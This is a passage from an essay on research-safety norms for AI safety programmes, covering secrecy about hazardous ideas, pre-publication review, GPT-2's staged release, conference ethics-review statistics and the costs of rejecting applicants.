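This is much more reasonable, and one critic thought it added little to the ordinary rule of respecting a confidence. Its weakness is that a person could bind many listeners by telling them an obvious idea and calling it hazardous. Once people have heard an idea, they also tend to overestimate how soon they would have thought of it themselves. A simple improvement would be to ask for a promise of confidence before revealing the idea, so that the listener can refuse. A new fellow may not know which ideas others consider dangerous, so asking a mentor is more practical than guessing.

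### The call to stop publishing

A more radical proposal is that alignment researchers should stop publishing ideas about AI almost entirely. Its supporters argue that far more people are trying to build powerful AI than to make it safe, and that nearly any insight will help both groups. They would share research only privately with people they trust, although they admit that no system for this exists. They also think that calling an idea dangerous doesn't help, because it draws readers' attention to something powerful.

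Some defenders of publishing say that people think best when they can write openly and have others correct them, and that secrecy would also make it harder to involve academics, whose support has mattered for policy. Others argue that ideas that speed up AI are hard to find. The literature is full of clever suggestions that did not work, and companies have more suggestions than they can test and don't know which ones work. A newcomer with an untested idea is therefore likely to overestimate its danger, and nobody can correct the mistake if the newcomer keeps the idea secret.

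On this view, people should handle an idea more carefully when there is stronger evidence that it works. Speculation about how models represent concepts would usually be fine to share. A tested method that cuts the cost of training, or working code that defeats a safeguard, would call for a private conversation before being shared.

The relative size of the safety and capabilities research communities also affects whether secrecy helps. Suppose that ten people work on capabilities for every equally able person who works on safety. Even if every safety paper helped capabilities as much as a capabilities paper does, withholding them all would slow capabilities research by only about 9%, from 11 units of progress to 10. Secrecy would then do more harm than good if it slowed safety research by more than 9%. If a safety paper helped capabilities only a fifth as much, that threshold would fall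 to about 2%. Being unable to read each other's work would very probably slow safety researchers by more than that.

The main weakness of this calculation is that it treats all papers as average. A paper that introduces a widely adopted method could matter more than hundreds of others, and supporters of secrecy cite reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. But the fact that a few papers may be very harmful is a better reason to withhold those few than to withhold everything. A researcher can withhold the most dangerous 2% of findings and still let colleagues build on the rest.

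The main dispute is over research on the internal workings of models. Sceptics of secrecy have asked for one example of a major advance in capabilities that clearly depended on such research. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* partly answers them by describing two papers on new language model designs, H3 and Hyena, that drew on studies of how existing models work. The Hyena paper said that it would not have been possible without such research. The case study concludes that these designs probably won't bring powerful AI much closer, but that the risk deserves more attention than its author had given it.

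Some researchers favour a middle course, in which people promise not to use each other's insights to advance capabilities, share those insights freely across organisations, and keep the riskiest ones from everyone else. This would preserve much of the benefit of criticism. But it would put newcomers, who may need the feedback most, at a disadvantage because nobody yet has a reason to trust them.

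### Evidence that the norms prevent harm

The case for these norms depends mostly on reasoning and models. Bostrom listed ways that information can do harm but did not try to measure how common or serious they are. The probabilities in Conjecture's policy are illustrations, and MIRI relied on what researchers said about their own thinking. H3 and Hyena are evidence that findings can pass from safety research to capabilities research, but not that a norm would have prevented this or that preventing it would have mattered. Guesses about how much such norms could affect the speed of AI progress range from almost nothing to about 10%.

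The effect of these norms is hard to measure because, when researchers keep a finding secret, nobody sees what would have happened after its release. An organisation with access lists could still learn a good deal by counting known leaks and recording how long people wait for permission to share and how often projects are reclassified.

A group that withholds an idea could also check how soon someone else publishes it. Suppose that five other groups each have about a 20% chance a year of finding and publishing the same idea. Secrecy would then delay publication by about a year on average, or by about six months if recruitment doubled the number of other groups. A year's delay might be very valuable for an attack that developers can defend against within a few weeks, provided that someone tells them about it, but it would be much less valuable for an attack that nobody knows how to defend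 against.

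## Review before publication

After researchers finish a result, someone else can decide whether to release it and in what form. This is the last chance to keep a hazardous finding from spreading, because nobody can recall a paper or a model's weights once others have copied them.

### How a review works

Suppose a fellow finds a cheap way to make a commercial AI model ignore its safeguards. The fellow or their mentor sends a draft to a reviewer, who might be a senior colleague, a company's publication team or a conference's ethics committee.

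The reviewer first asks what the draft adds to published work. If the attack is a small variation on a well-known one, holding it back protects almost nobody. The reviewer then considers who would gain from it. A working script helps people with little skill, while a general explanation mostly helps experts, who might have worked it out anyway. The reviewer also checks how far the finding has already spread through talks, shared code or earlier drafts. Finally, defenders may need to know about it, since a developer can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, and other developers may have the same one.

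The decision depends on the answers. If defenders gain at least as much as attackers, the reviewer can approve full release. If the company can repair the flaw, a delay makes sense. If other people discover this attack at random, once a year on average, and the repair takes a month, there is only about an 8% chance that someone else will find it before the repair is ready. Immediate publication would give it to everyone. The reviewer could also ask the fellow to remove the code, share the full paper only with developers and trusted researchers, or not publish at all. Withholding the paper is the hardest option to justify for long, because most defenders learn nothing.

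Organisations differ in who makes the final decision. Conjecture needs the agreement of project members and outsiders, while conferences leave the decision to their organisers. Under the January 2026 rules of FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, a reviewer ticks a box to flag a concern and can explain it in a separate field. The programme chairs study the paper to confirm the concern, may bring in reviewers with relevant expertise, and then decide.

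NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, does not publicly label flagged papers, and authors may publish their ethics reviews only if their paper is accepted (Hyland and Moss, 2026, *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Ethics Reviewers*). This confidentiality protects authors from false alarms and avoids drawing attention to a hazard, but it also means that outsiders learn little about the papers that worried reviewers most.

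### Self-assessment forms

Authors often review their own work first, using a form. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed a form for safety papers called an X-Risk Sheet. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. They warned that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire, and wanted researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities.

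Hendrycks and Mazeika did not think every project should have to show that it directly prevents a particular failure, because accidents also have many indirect causes that research can help with, such as competitive pressure or a poor safety culture. This is reasonable, but it makes a favourable self-assessment easy to write, because almost any safety project can claim to improve the field's culture. Hendrycks and collaborators attached completed sheets to some of their later papers, but the form did not become a standard requirement.

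NeurIPS has its own checklist, with questions on whether the research follows the conference's code of ethics and whether the paper discusses possible harm to society as well as benefits. *ARA* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to check whether research is reproducible, includes a completed copy. The answer to the code of ethics question is yes, with one sentence stating that the authors had reviewed and followed the code. That may well be true, but the answer includes no details that a reviewer could check.

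*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that authors' checklist answers were not enough for ethics reviewers, who in practice had to read the whole paper. A form would be more useful if authors had to give facts, such as the closest published attack, who has already seen the result, and whether the affected company knows about it.

### The staged release of GPT-2

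The best-known attempt to delay a release on safety grounds began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published only a small version at first because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It released larger versions over the next nine months while it studied the risks with outside partners. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions.

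| Release in 2019 | Parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, one reason it gave was that the model's text was only slightly more credible than the previous version's. Other partners had shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and that determined people could build similar models.

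CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that Connor Leahy, then an independent researcher, replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish the result in defiance of OpenAI. After talking with OpenAI and other researchers, Leahy decided to keep it private. Leahy was later running Conjecture when it adopted its secrecy policy. It is encouraging that an outsider changed course after a conversation, but the delay in GPT-2's release was fragile, since one person could have ended it.

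When OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, many machine-learning researchers accused it of creating hype and making its work harder to verify, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the experiment. It is still unclear who was right, because the lack of visible misuse could mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or that nobody noticed the misuse. By November 2019, other developers had already released larger models, so the final delay probably prevented little misuse.

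*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, presents staged release as a way to gain time to analyse risks and benefits as models grow. This works only if the material held back for later stages stays secret until then. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

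Companies now often restrict access to a model's abilities instead of delaying the whole model. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, and that only trusted testers would at first get access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities. A fellow who posts code online can't tighten access later, as a company that keeps its model's weights can.

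### What conference ethics reviews have stopped

Conferences have published the most detailed figures on ethics review before publication. At NeurIPS in 2021, ordinary reviewers flagged papers that raised ethical concerns, and the organisers tried to assign two ethics reviewers to each. The chairs meant the reviews to educate authors, and usually asked only for more discussion of the possible harm. Some authors had to do more, such as run extra experiments or restrict access to their data. The organisers accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made changes, and all eight eventually appeared. They rejected one because its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes in time.

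Later counts are less complete. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) gives outcomes for papers presenting datasets and benchmarks. NeurIPS (2023) published the number of flags for the following year but not the papers' outcomes. ICLR, another large AI conference, accepted five papers conditionally in 2023. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) covers a leading conference on language processing.

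| Conference | Papers flagged or screened | Strongest outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | 265 of 9,122 | 8 conditional acceptances, 1 rejection |
| NeurIPS 2022, datasets and benchmarks | 81 | 4 recommended for rejection or conditional acceptance |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 | 5 conditional acceptances |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 502 of 13,321 | Not reported |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 4 recommended for rejection |

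Reviewers flag many papers that do not need a full ethics review. At ACL, only 75 of the 391 flagged papers needed one. In the main track of NeurIPS 2022, 103 of the 419 flagged papers had no apparent ethical issue, and reviewers gave no reason for over 112 of the flags. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* describes the same problem and warns that too many flags burden the process and may delay valuable research.

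These figures are also of little use for judging catastrophic risk. NeurIPS reviewers in 2023 could flag bias, privacy, legal compliance, plagiarism and several other concerns, but they had no separate category for research that might speed up dangerous AI. The nearest was "inappropriate potential applications and impact", which they used for 76 of the 395 papers flagged in the main track. Some concerns in 2021 were closer to the hazards that worry AI safety researchers. For example, some authors had described attacks on systems in public use without properly warning the organisations responsible.

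### Reading a low rejection count

One rejection among 9,122 papers could arise in very different ways, so it doesn't show that AI research is almost entirely safe. These invented examples with 10,000 finished papers show some of the ways.

| Explanation | Hazardous papers written | Held back by authors | Rejected | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few hazards exist | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Authors censor themselves | 100 | 99 | 1 | 0 |
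| The screen is weak | 100 | 0 | 1 | 99 |

The organisers would see one rejection each time. If authors censor themselves, the review might look pointless even though its existence makes them cautious. Authors might also hold back harmless papers, which nobody would see either.

A 2021 experiment gives direct evidence that the NeurIPS screen was weak. The organisers sent 882 papers to two independent committees. Reviewers on one committee flagged 23 papers and reviewers on the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the flags were not arbitrary. Still, a paper flagged by one committee had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other. Late in the process, the organisers searched for keywords and found more papers that reviewers should have flagged.

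The ethics specialists disagreed too. When two of them reviewed the same paper, only one found an ethical issue in 26% of cases, and neither found one in about 35%. Reviewers would probably agree more often about a serious hazard than about consent or copyright, but nobody has measured this.

If a conference rejects few papers as hazardous, it can't tell from that alone whether hazardous work is rare, authors are withholding it, or reviewers are missing it. To find out, the conference could have a second committee screen a sample of accepted papers. It could also tell reviewers that it may add a few invented papers with known hazards, then count how many they catch. Finally, it could survey authors anonymously about what they withheld and why.

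### Bird flu and the life-science journals

Life-science journals have considered dual-use research for much longer. In 2003, a group of leading journal editors agreed that some papers might need changes, or should not be published, if the potential harm outweighed the benefit.

In 2011, two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December, a US government biosecurity advisory board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers and new information, the board voted unanimously to support publishing one paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing the other. Both appeared within a few months.

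This is a rare example of a review that seriously considered redaction. The split vote suggests that experts can disagree about the same dangerous finding. The board also had no established way to share the missing details with the scientists and health officials who needed them, which made redaction less practical than it first seemed. An AI safety programme that wants the option of restricted access should therefore decide in advance who may see the full version.

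### The cryptography findings of 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found using an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them was of little use to criminals and helped cryptographers judge the designs.

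On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced more serious findings. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before the public and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models, and began adding safeguards to stop models from helping people develop similar attacks.

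The decision looks sound by the tests a reviewer would apply to the fellow's attack. The findings were apparently new, and attackers could gain a great deal from them. Defenders needed a warning but not the method, because they could switch to newer "post-quantum" standards that don't have the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027. Adversaries learned from the announcement that there was something to find, but organisations would have been hard to persuade to hurry without a reason.

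Secrecy also makes the companies' conduct difficult to judge. They said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders cannot check this without the dates. Two companies made such discoveries separately, so a third group might too, and withholding the methods would probably keep them from others for only a limited time.

The *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to a wire report in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The agency did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The companies appeared to be continuing the research, and argued that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If the newspaper's account is right, the government had less influence over what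 the companies studied than over what they disclosed.

The case shows that large laboratories can keep a finding confidential, at least for a while, and coordinate with a rival and a government. But it is only one case, the danger was unusually obvious, and both companies had a strong interest in appearing responsible.

How a company handles a hazardous result is almost no guide to what an independent newcomer would do. A company can limit access to a few employees and has staff who deal with governments. A fellow working alone may not recognise the hazard, know whom to tell or get a reply, and may already have posted the result hoping to find a job. If a programme names someone for alumni to consult, that person should also be able to contact companies and officials on their behalf.

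### Reviewers with commercial interests

A company can also use review to protect its business. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, partly by delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Current and former staff said the company was reluctant to release work that competitors could use or that made Google's models look bad. They also said it had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation.

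A person close to Google DeepMind disputed this last point, telling the newspaper that the lab routinely published such work after giving the affected company a chance to fix the flaws. Google DeepMind said its new policies preserved researchers' ability to publish and contribute to the wider field. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without seeing the papers and the reasons for each decision.

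Delaying a paper may serve both safety and the company's business, since a paper that would help competitors build stronger models could also speed up dangerous AI. The two conflict more clearly when a paper reveals that the company's own product is unsafe, because withholding it protects sales but leaves users and regulators falsely reassured. Reviewers should therefore record whether they made a decision for safety or business reasons, and researchers should be able to appeal to someone who doesn't answer to the product team.

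Outside reviewers may also have a conflict of interest if the company controls their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board could decide who gets early access during a staged release, so that auditors need not fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. The same approach could work for unpublished findings, though each board member would be one more person who could leak them.

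### Reviews that come too late

By the time a paper reaches a formal reviewer, its authors have usually finished the experiments and told colleagues about them. One of the bird flu teams presented its findings at a scientific meeting before the advisory board considered the case. Similarly, if a fellow's paper were reviewed after the MATS symposium, the audience would already have heard details that the review might remove.

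Reviewers who see a project late also have little influence over the research itself. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* compared the original and later versions of 446 papers that ICLR reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds and that appeared elsewhere after being rejected or withdrawn.

| Change related to the ethics concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 |
| Mainly different wording or more discussion | 153 |
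| Changed procedures, methods or both | 76 |

In 83% of cases, the authors had not changed the methods or procedures that worried the reviewer. In the 25 review histories that the researchers read closely, authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected.

The true effect of review may be somewhat larger, since the study could not include projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and those could be the most dangerous ones. Some flags are also mistaken, so an unchanged method does not mean that the research was harmful. On the other hand, some of the 76 projects may have changed for reasons unrelated to the reviewer.

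A rejected paper can also appear at another conference or on its authors' own website. Organisers of security conferences raise this objection in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), an interview study. One interviewee wondered whether smaller conferences would eventually copy the standards of the leading ones. That might improve research conduct in general, but it would not contain a hazardous finding, because a single leak would make it public.

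To save effort in 2023, ICLR gave priority in ethics review to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10. This policy suits a conference that wants to control what it endorses, but it is much less suited to containing hazards, because a badly written paper with a working attack would get a low score and its authors could post it anyway.

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* recommends a separate ethics submission early enough for authors to change their experiments. Stanford's review of grant applicants already works this way. A simpler rule for AI safety fellows would be to talk to a reviewer as soon as a result looks hazardous, before presenting it or sharing the code. The later review could then be short.

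### More papers than reviewers can read

Even a well-designed review fails if reviewers don't have time to do it properly. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. AI tools have since made papers much easier to produce. *Explaining the New Policies*, from STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, puts ICLR submissions for 2027 at 60,000, up from 20,000 a year earlier.

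Those numbers would overwhelm ethics review as conferences have usually run it. Reviewers flagged 1,100 ICLR papers in 2026, or about 5.5%. At the same rate, 60,000 submissions would produce 3,300 flags. If each flagged paper needed two ethics reviewers, and each reviewer could handle 4 or 5 papers, as at NeurIPS in 2021, ICLR would need around 1,500 ethics reviewers. NeurIPS recruited 105 in 2021 and 396 in 2023.

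STOC's organisers tried to prevent a similar surge in submissions in their field. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each received about 800 submissions, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. They also worried about papers whose authors had used AI to solve a problem without understanding it. For 2027, they limited each author to five submissions and required authors to give their names and submit a video explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI tools.

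STOC still received more than that, with 1,665 submissions. That is about 17 papers for each of the 99 programme committee members, even if only one member reads each paper, compared with 8 in earlier years. The rules may still have helped, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them. But a limit on papers per author does little if growth comes from more people submitting.

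ICLR has gone further for 2027, with a limit of 20 papers for established authors and one for people who have never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. The rule does not limit how many newcomers can submit.

Neither conference designed these limits to catch hazardous findings. STOC also requires authors to post each paper on a public preprint site before the deadline, so any hazard in the paper is likely to be public before the committee has read it. The rule encourages authors to submit finished work and lets reviewers use AI tools without breaking confidentiality.

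Reviewers could use AI tools to sort papers by risk and read only the most worrying ones closely. The tools would have to miss very few hazards, because people would probably stop checking the papers marked as safe. Authors could also rewrite a paper until the tools passed it. A training programme with about a hundred fellows has a much easier task than a conference. If mentors referred only the few results that seemed hazardous, one experienced person could read them all in full, but the programme would then depend on mentors to notice the hazards.

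## Valuable contributors lost or discouraged

Filters can also deprive the field of good people and good work. A programme may reject an able applicant, and some able people never apply. Others leave the field after a rejection, or stay but avoid useful projects for fear of doing harm. Programmes record only the rejections, and they rarely learn which of those were mistakes.

### Able people turned away

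In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, Lawrence Chan describes the discouraging starts of several established researchers, including Chan's own. In 2015, a workshop organiser told Chan that someone with Chan's mathematics was unlikely to contribute to AI safety. OpenAI turned Chan down for internships in 2017 and 2018 without an interview. By early 2023, Chan was working on the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and had contributed to at least five papers in the previous year.

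Beth Barnes, who ran that team, had once spent most of a research internship stuck on a bug she had created, and decided that technical research was a poor fit for her. No large technology company offered her an internship interview, and managers at an AI laboratory later discussed firing her. She also probably scored below the usual cutoff on the coding test for a machine-learning bootcamp. The bootcamp admitted her anyway, and when she worked alongside supposedly stronger programmers, she found that the gap between them was small.

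These stories show that assessors make such mistakes, but not how often. If programmes rejected 1,000 people and 10 of them later became leading researchers, those 10 could tell the same stories whether 10 or 200 of the others were equally able but had given up.

Employers can reject good candidates through clerical errors rather than poor judgment. Barnes knows of at least one such case, in which the employer later hired the candidate, and suspects that others go unnoticed.

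A first rejection from MATS is evidently a poor guide to whether mentors will want someone later. In the summer 2026 round, 567 applicants said they had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors put 15.2% of them on their lists, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants made up 86 of the 188 listed people in the comparison, or 46%. MATS did not ask how their earlier applications had ended, but it had presumably rejected most of them.

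In the analysis's table, among empirical applicants who reached mentors, 25.9% of returning applicants made a list, compared with 14.6% of newcomers, although their average rubric scores were almost equal. These figures seem to contradict the analysis's written conclusion that mentors treated the two groups much the same once both had passed the early stages. Returning applicants may have improved, learned how to apply, or been the most promising of those rejected. If they had improved, the earlier rejections may have been correct at the time.

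Programmes turn away prospective mentors too. MATS accepted all of them in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026, according to a comment in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. A wrong decision about a mentor could do more harm than one about a fellow, because a mentor can supervise several people.

### People who never apply

Chan often meets people who are clearly qualified for jobs at organisations that would like to hire them, but who don't apply. Some were too scared to apply for any technical research job after one bad conversation with a leading researcher. Chan thinks self-doubt holds people back more than criticism from others does. This is one researcher's impression, based only on people close enough to the field to have met Chan.

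People with long careers elsewhere face other obstacles. Several people in AI safety told one public health worker that former government staff are too rigid for the field. Another experienced professional went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. People with savings can keep trying for that long, but others may decide not to apply.

Self-doubt is probably a bad filter for harm. Some of the people it keeps away would have been unsuitable, and a few might have done harm, but a careful person who worries about making mistakes may be more likely to stay away than a reckless one. In the invented pool of 980 good applicants and 20 harmful ones, suppose fear of rejection keeps away a fifth of the good applicants and none of the harmful ones. The share of harmful applicants would rise from 2% to about 2.5%.

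Organisations that run introductory courses could measure this loss fairly easily by asking former participants whether they applied for anything afterwards and, if not, why.

### People who leave after a rejection

Chan has also spoken to a few people who gave up on AI safety after being rejected by MATS or by a training programme at Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Nobody has counted such people. The closest evidence comes from science funding, where researchers have compared applicants who narrowly missed a grant with those who narrowly won one.

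*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch programme that gives €250,000 grants to people who recently finished a doctorate. The "Matthew effect" is the tendency for early success to bring more success. The table compares applicants ranked just below and just above the cutoff.

| Later outcome | Narrowly missed | Narrowly won |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
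| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Winning the early grant did not measurably increase publications or citations, so better research does not seem to explain the gap. Applicants who narrowly missed it were no more likely than winners to have left academia or moved abroad, but many had chosen not to compete again.

About 25% of the near misses who applied for a mid-career grant won one, compared with 44% of the earlier winners who applied. If near misses had applied as often as earlier winners and still won 25% of the time, roughly 15% of them would have received a grant instead of 10%, which would have closed nearly a third of the gap between the two groups.

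The effect may be smaller elsewhere. In later data from 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America, 20% of narrow winners and 18% of near misses went on to win further funding. Those data suggest that early winners do better later mainly because they apply more often, since reviewers did not give them higher scores.

In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) compared junior scientists who applied for US National Institutes of Health grants between 1990 and 2005, 623 of whom narrowly missed funding and 561 of whom narrowly won it. They estimated that a near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the agency's grant system over the next ten years by 12.6 percentage points. Some of those who disappeared may have continued their research with other funding or in industry.

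If a near miss had the same effect at MATS, about 8 of the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list would leave because of it. The true number could easily be higher, because newcomers have invested less in the field than scientists who already run a laboratory, or lower, because newcomers have more programmes to try.

### Why the people who remain look stronger

Wang and colleagues also found that near misses who stayed in the system outperformed narrow winners. Over the next five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners'. The researchers suggest that failure may teach useful lessons or strengthen people's resolve.

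The same pattern can appear even if nobody improves. Suppose two groups each contain 50 strong researchers, whose papers each have a 20% chance of being highly cited, and 50 weaker ones, whose papers each have a 10% chance. One group wins grants and everyone stays, so the average chance is 15%. In the other group, 20 of the weaker researchers give up after a rejection, and the average among the remaining 80 rises to about 16%. Those 80 look better than the grant winners, but if everyone who stays writes one paper, they produce 13 highly cited papers on average, while the winners produce 15.

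To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues removed enough low-performing winners to make the two groups' exit rates equal. The near misses still did better. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because staying may depend more on ability among near misses than among winners. Suppose only the strongest 60 of 100 near misses stay, while 72 of 100 winners stay regardless of ability. Removing the 12 weakest of those winners leaves 60 people in each group, but the remaining winners are roughly as strong as the top 83% of all winners, while the remaining near misses are the top 60% of all near misses.

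Data from six funders favour this explanation. Near misses who reapplied had more citations than narrow winners who reapplied, but they had also tended to have more before the first decision. When the comparison included people who never reapplied, the difference in later citations disappeared. A programme therefore shouldn't assume that rejection helps people just because those who reapply are impressive. Wang and colleagues themselves warn against deliberately creating obstacles for junior scientists.

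### The cost of rules on dangerous pathogens

Rules meant to prevent harm can also slow research for people who stay. In the United States, the PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 restricted who could handle germs and toxins usable as weapons, and required detailed records of these materials. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compares research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover.

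The main measure was the number of papers published per million dollars of US research funding. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that this fell from 17 before 2002 to 3 afterwards for anthrax. Graber reports in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* that it fell from 14 to 6 for Ebola.

Scientists' accounts suggest that the rules caused part of this fall. Some told Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, that paperwork had doubled the time their work took, and that research money was going to guards, cameras and walls. They had to record precise volumes when moving a sample between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, a US Army virologist, told Grant that clearance for the highest-security laboratory took about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months before they could begin training in a less restricted laboratory.

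But the fall in papers per dollar probably overstates how much the rules hindered research. US spending on biodefence rose from about $700 million in 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002, and such a sudden increase would reduce papers per dollar even without new rules, because laboratories take years to build and papers take years to write. Research was also becoming more expensive. According to the US National Science Foundation, spending per paper in academic life sciences rose by 81% between 1994 and 2011, after inflation. Even that whole increase would only have reduced anthrax research from 17 papers per million dollars to about 9, so it can't fully explain the fall to 3. A count of papers also doesn't measure how useful they were, or whether the rules prevented a theft or an attack.

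Dias and colleagues found that the numbers of papers, authors and new authors in the field all rose after 2002, despite the laws. Authors also entered and left the field more quickly than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. Some may have left because of the rules, while others may have come for the new funding and stayed only briefly. *Opportunity cost case studies BSAT regulations and DURC policies* (2018), an assessment of US rules on dangerous pathogens and research open to misuse, lists abandoned projects and lost training among the rules' possible harms. Counts of published papers do not capture most of these harms.

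An AI safety programme would risk similar problems if it required approval for every experiment. A rule that applied only to sharing hazardous results would affect far fewer people and take much less of their time.

### Useful work that researchers avoid

Researchers sometimes hold back even when no rule requires it. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance* discusses people who keep alignment research private, or avoid some kinds of it, because they fear it will speed up AI. One of its examples is MIRI's policy of not disclosing research by default. MIRI's remark about its researchers' reluctance to think about some ideas comes closest to a first-hand account of avoidance.

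Researchers have written online about whether to withhold a finding until somebody else publishes it, or whether their own work might help cause a catastrophe. These accounts are anecdotal, and most concern withheld findings rather than abandoned projects. No survey seems to have measured how many AI safety researchers have dropped useful work because of such concerns. Dropping some of the projects may also have been the right decision because they were too dangerous to pursue.

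Newcomers probably misjudge this more often than experienced researchers do, because they know less about what others have published. A fellow might abandon a project over an idea that every large AI company tested years ago.

Unlike serious harm, this loss may be common enough to measure with a survey. If 300 randomly chosen researchers responded and 10% said they had dropped a project in the past year for fear of speeding up AI or helping people misuse it, the margin of error would be between 3 and 4 percentage points. Those who had dropped projects could describe them anonymously, and experienced colleagues could judge how many were actually hazardous. People might leave out the ideas that worried them most, but even a rough count would be an improvement.

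### Who bears the false alarms

A wrong rejection does less damage to someone who can wait six months and apply again, as the returning MATS applicants who made a mentor's list had been able to do. People who need a salary, have children to support or depend on a work visa may have to take another job instead.

Screening may also exclude a disproportionate share of applicants whose writing looks AI-generated. In summer 2026, MATS ran applicants' explanations of which AI risks matter most through a detection tool. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that mentors listed 5.1% of the 430 people whose explanation was flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose explanation looked fully human. At the higher rate, mentors would have listed about 20 more of the flagged applicants.

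It is unclear how many of those 20 lost out because of suspicion rather than weaker applications, and some may have used AI only to correct their English. The tool flagged about half of the answers to questions for the technical governance track, but only 33% to 38% of those for the empirical track. Governance applicants may have used AI more, or the tool may react to the style of policy writing, which would make an automatic penalty particularly unfair to them.

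The effects of rejection may also differ between men and women. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a study of applicants in the United Kingdom, found that an early grant increased later research income but made no other difference to academic output overall. But women who won a grant improved their citations and influence more than women who did not. If the grant caused this, a mistaken rejection could harm a woman's career more than the overall results suggest.

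### Keeping good people in the field

Telling narrowly rejected applicants how close they came is probably the easiest remedy. Bol and colleagues recommend it because people who wrote good proposals may otherwise conclude that another attempt is pointless. They did not test the idea. A programme could give this information more reliably than detailed advice, since assessors often disagree about an applicant's weaknesses. It would have to be more careful when rejecting someone over a risk of harm, because a dishonest applicant could use a full explanation to pass next time. It could still describe the concern in general terms and let the applicant respond.

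Personal invitations to reapply would directly address the gap in applications. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research gives bridge grants to some highly ranked applicants it could not fund, and the later advantage of early winners was less evident there than at other funders. The grants may be one reason, but comparing funders can't establish that.

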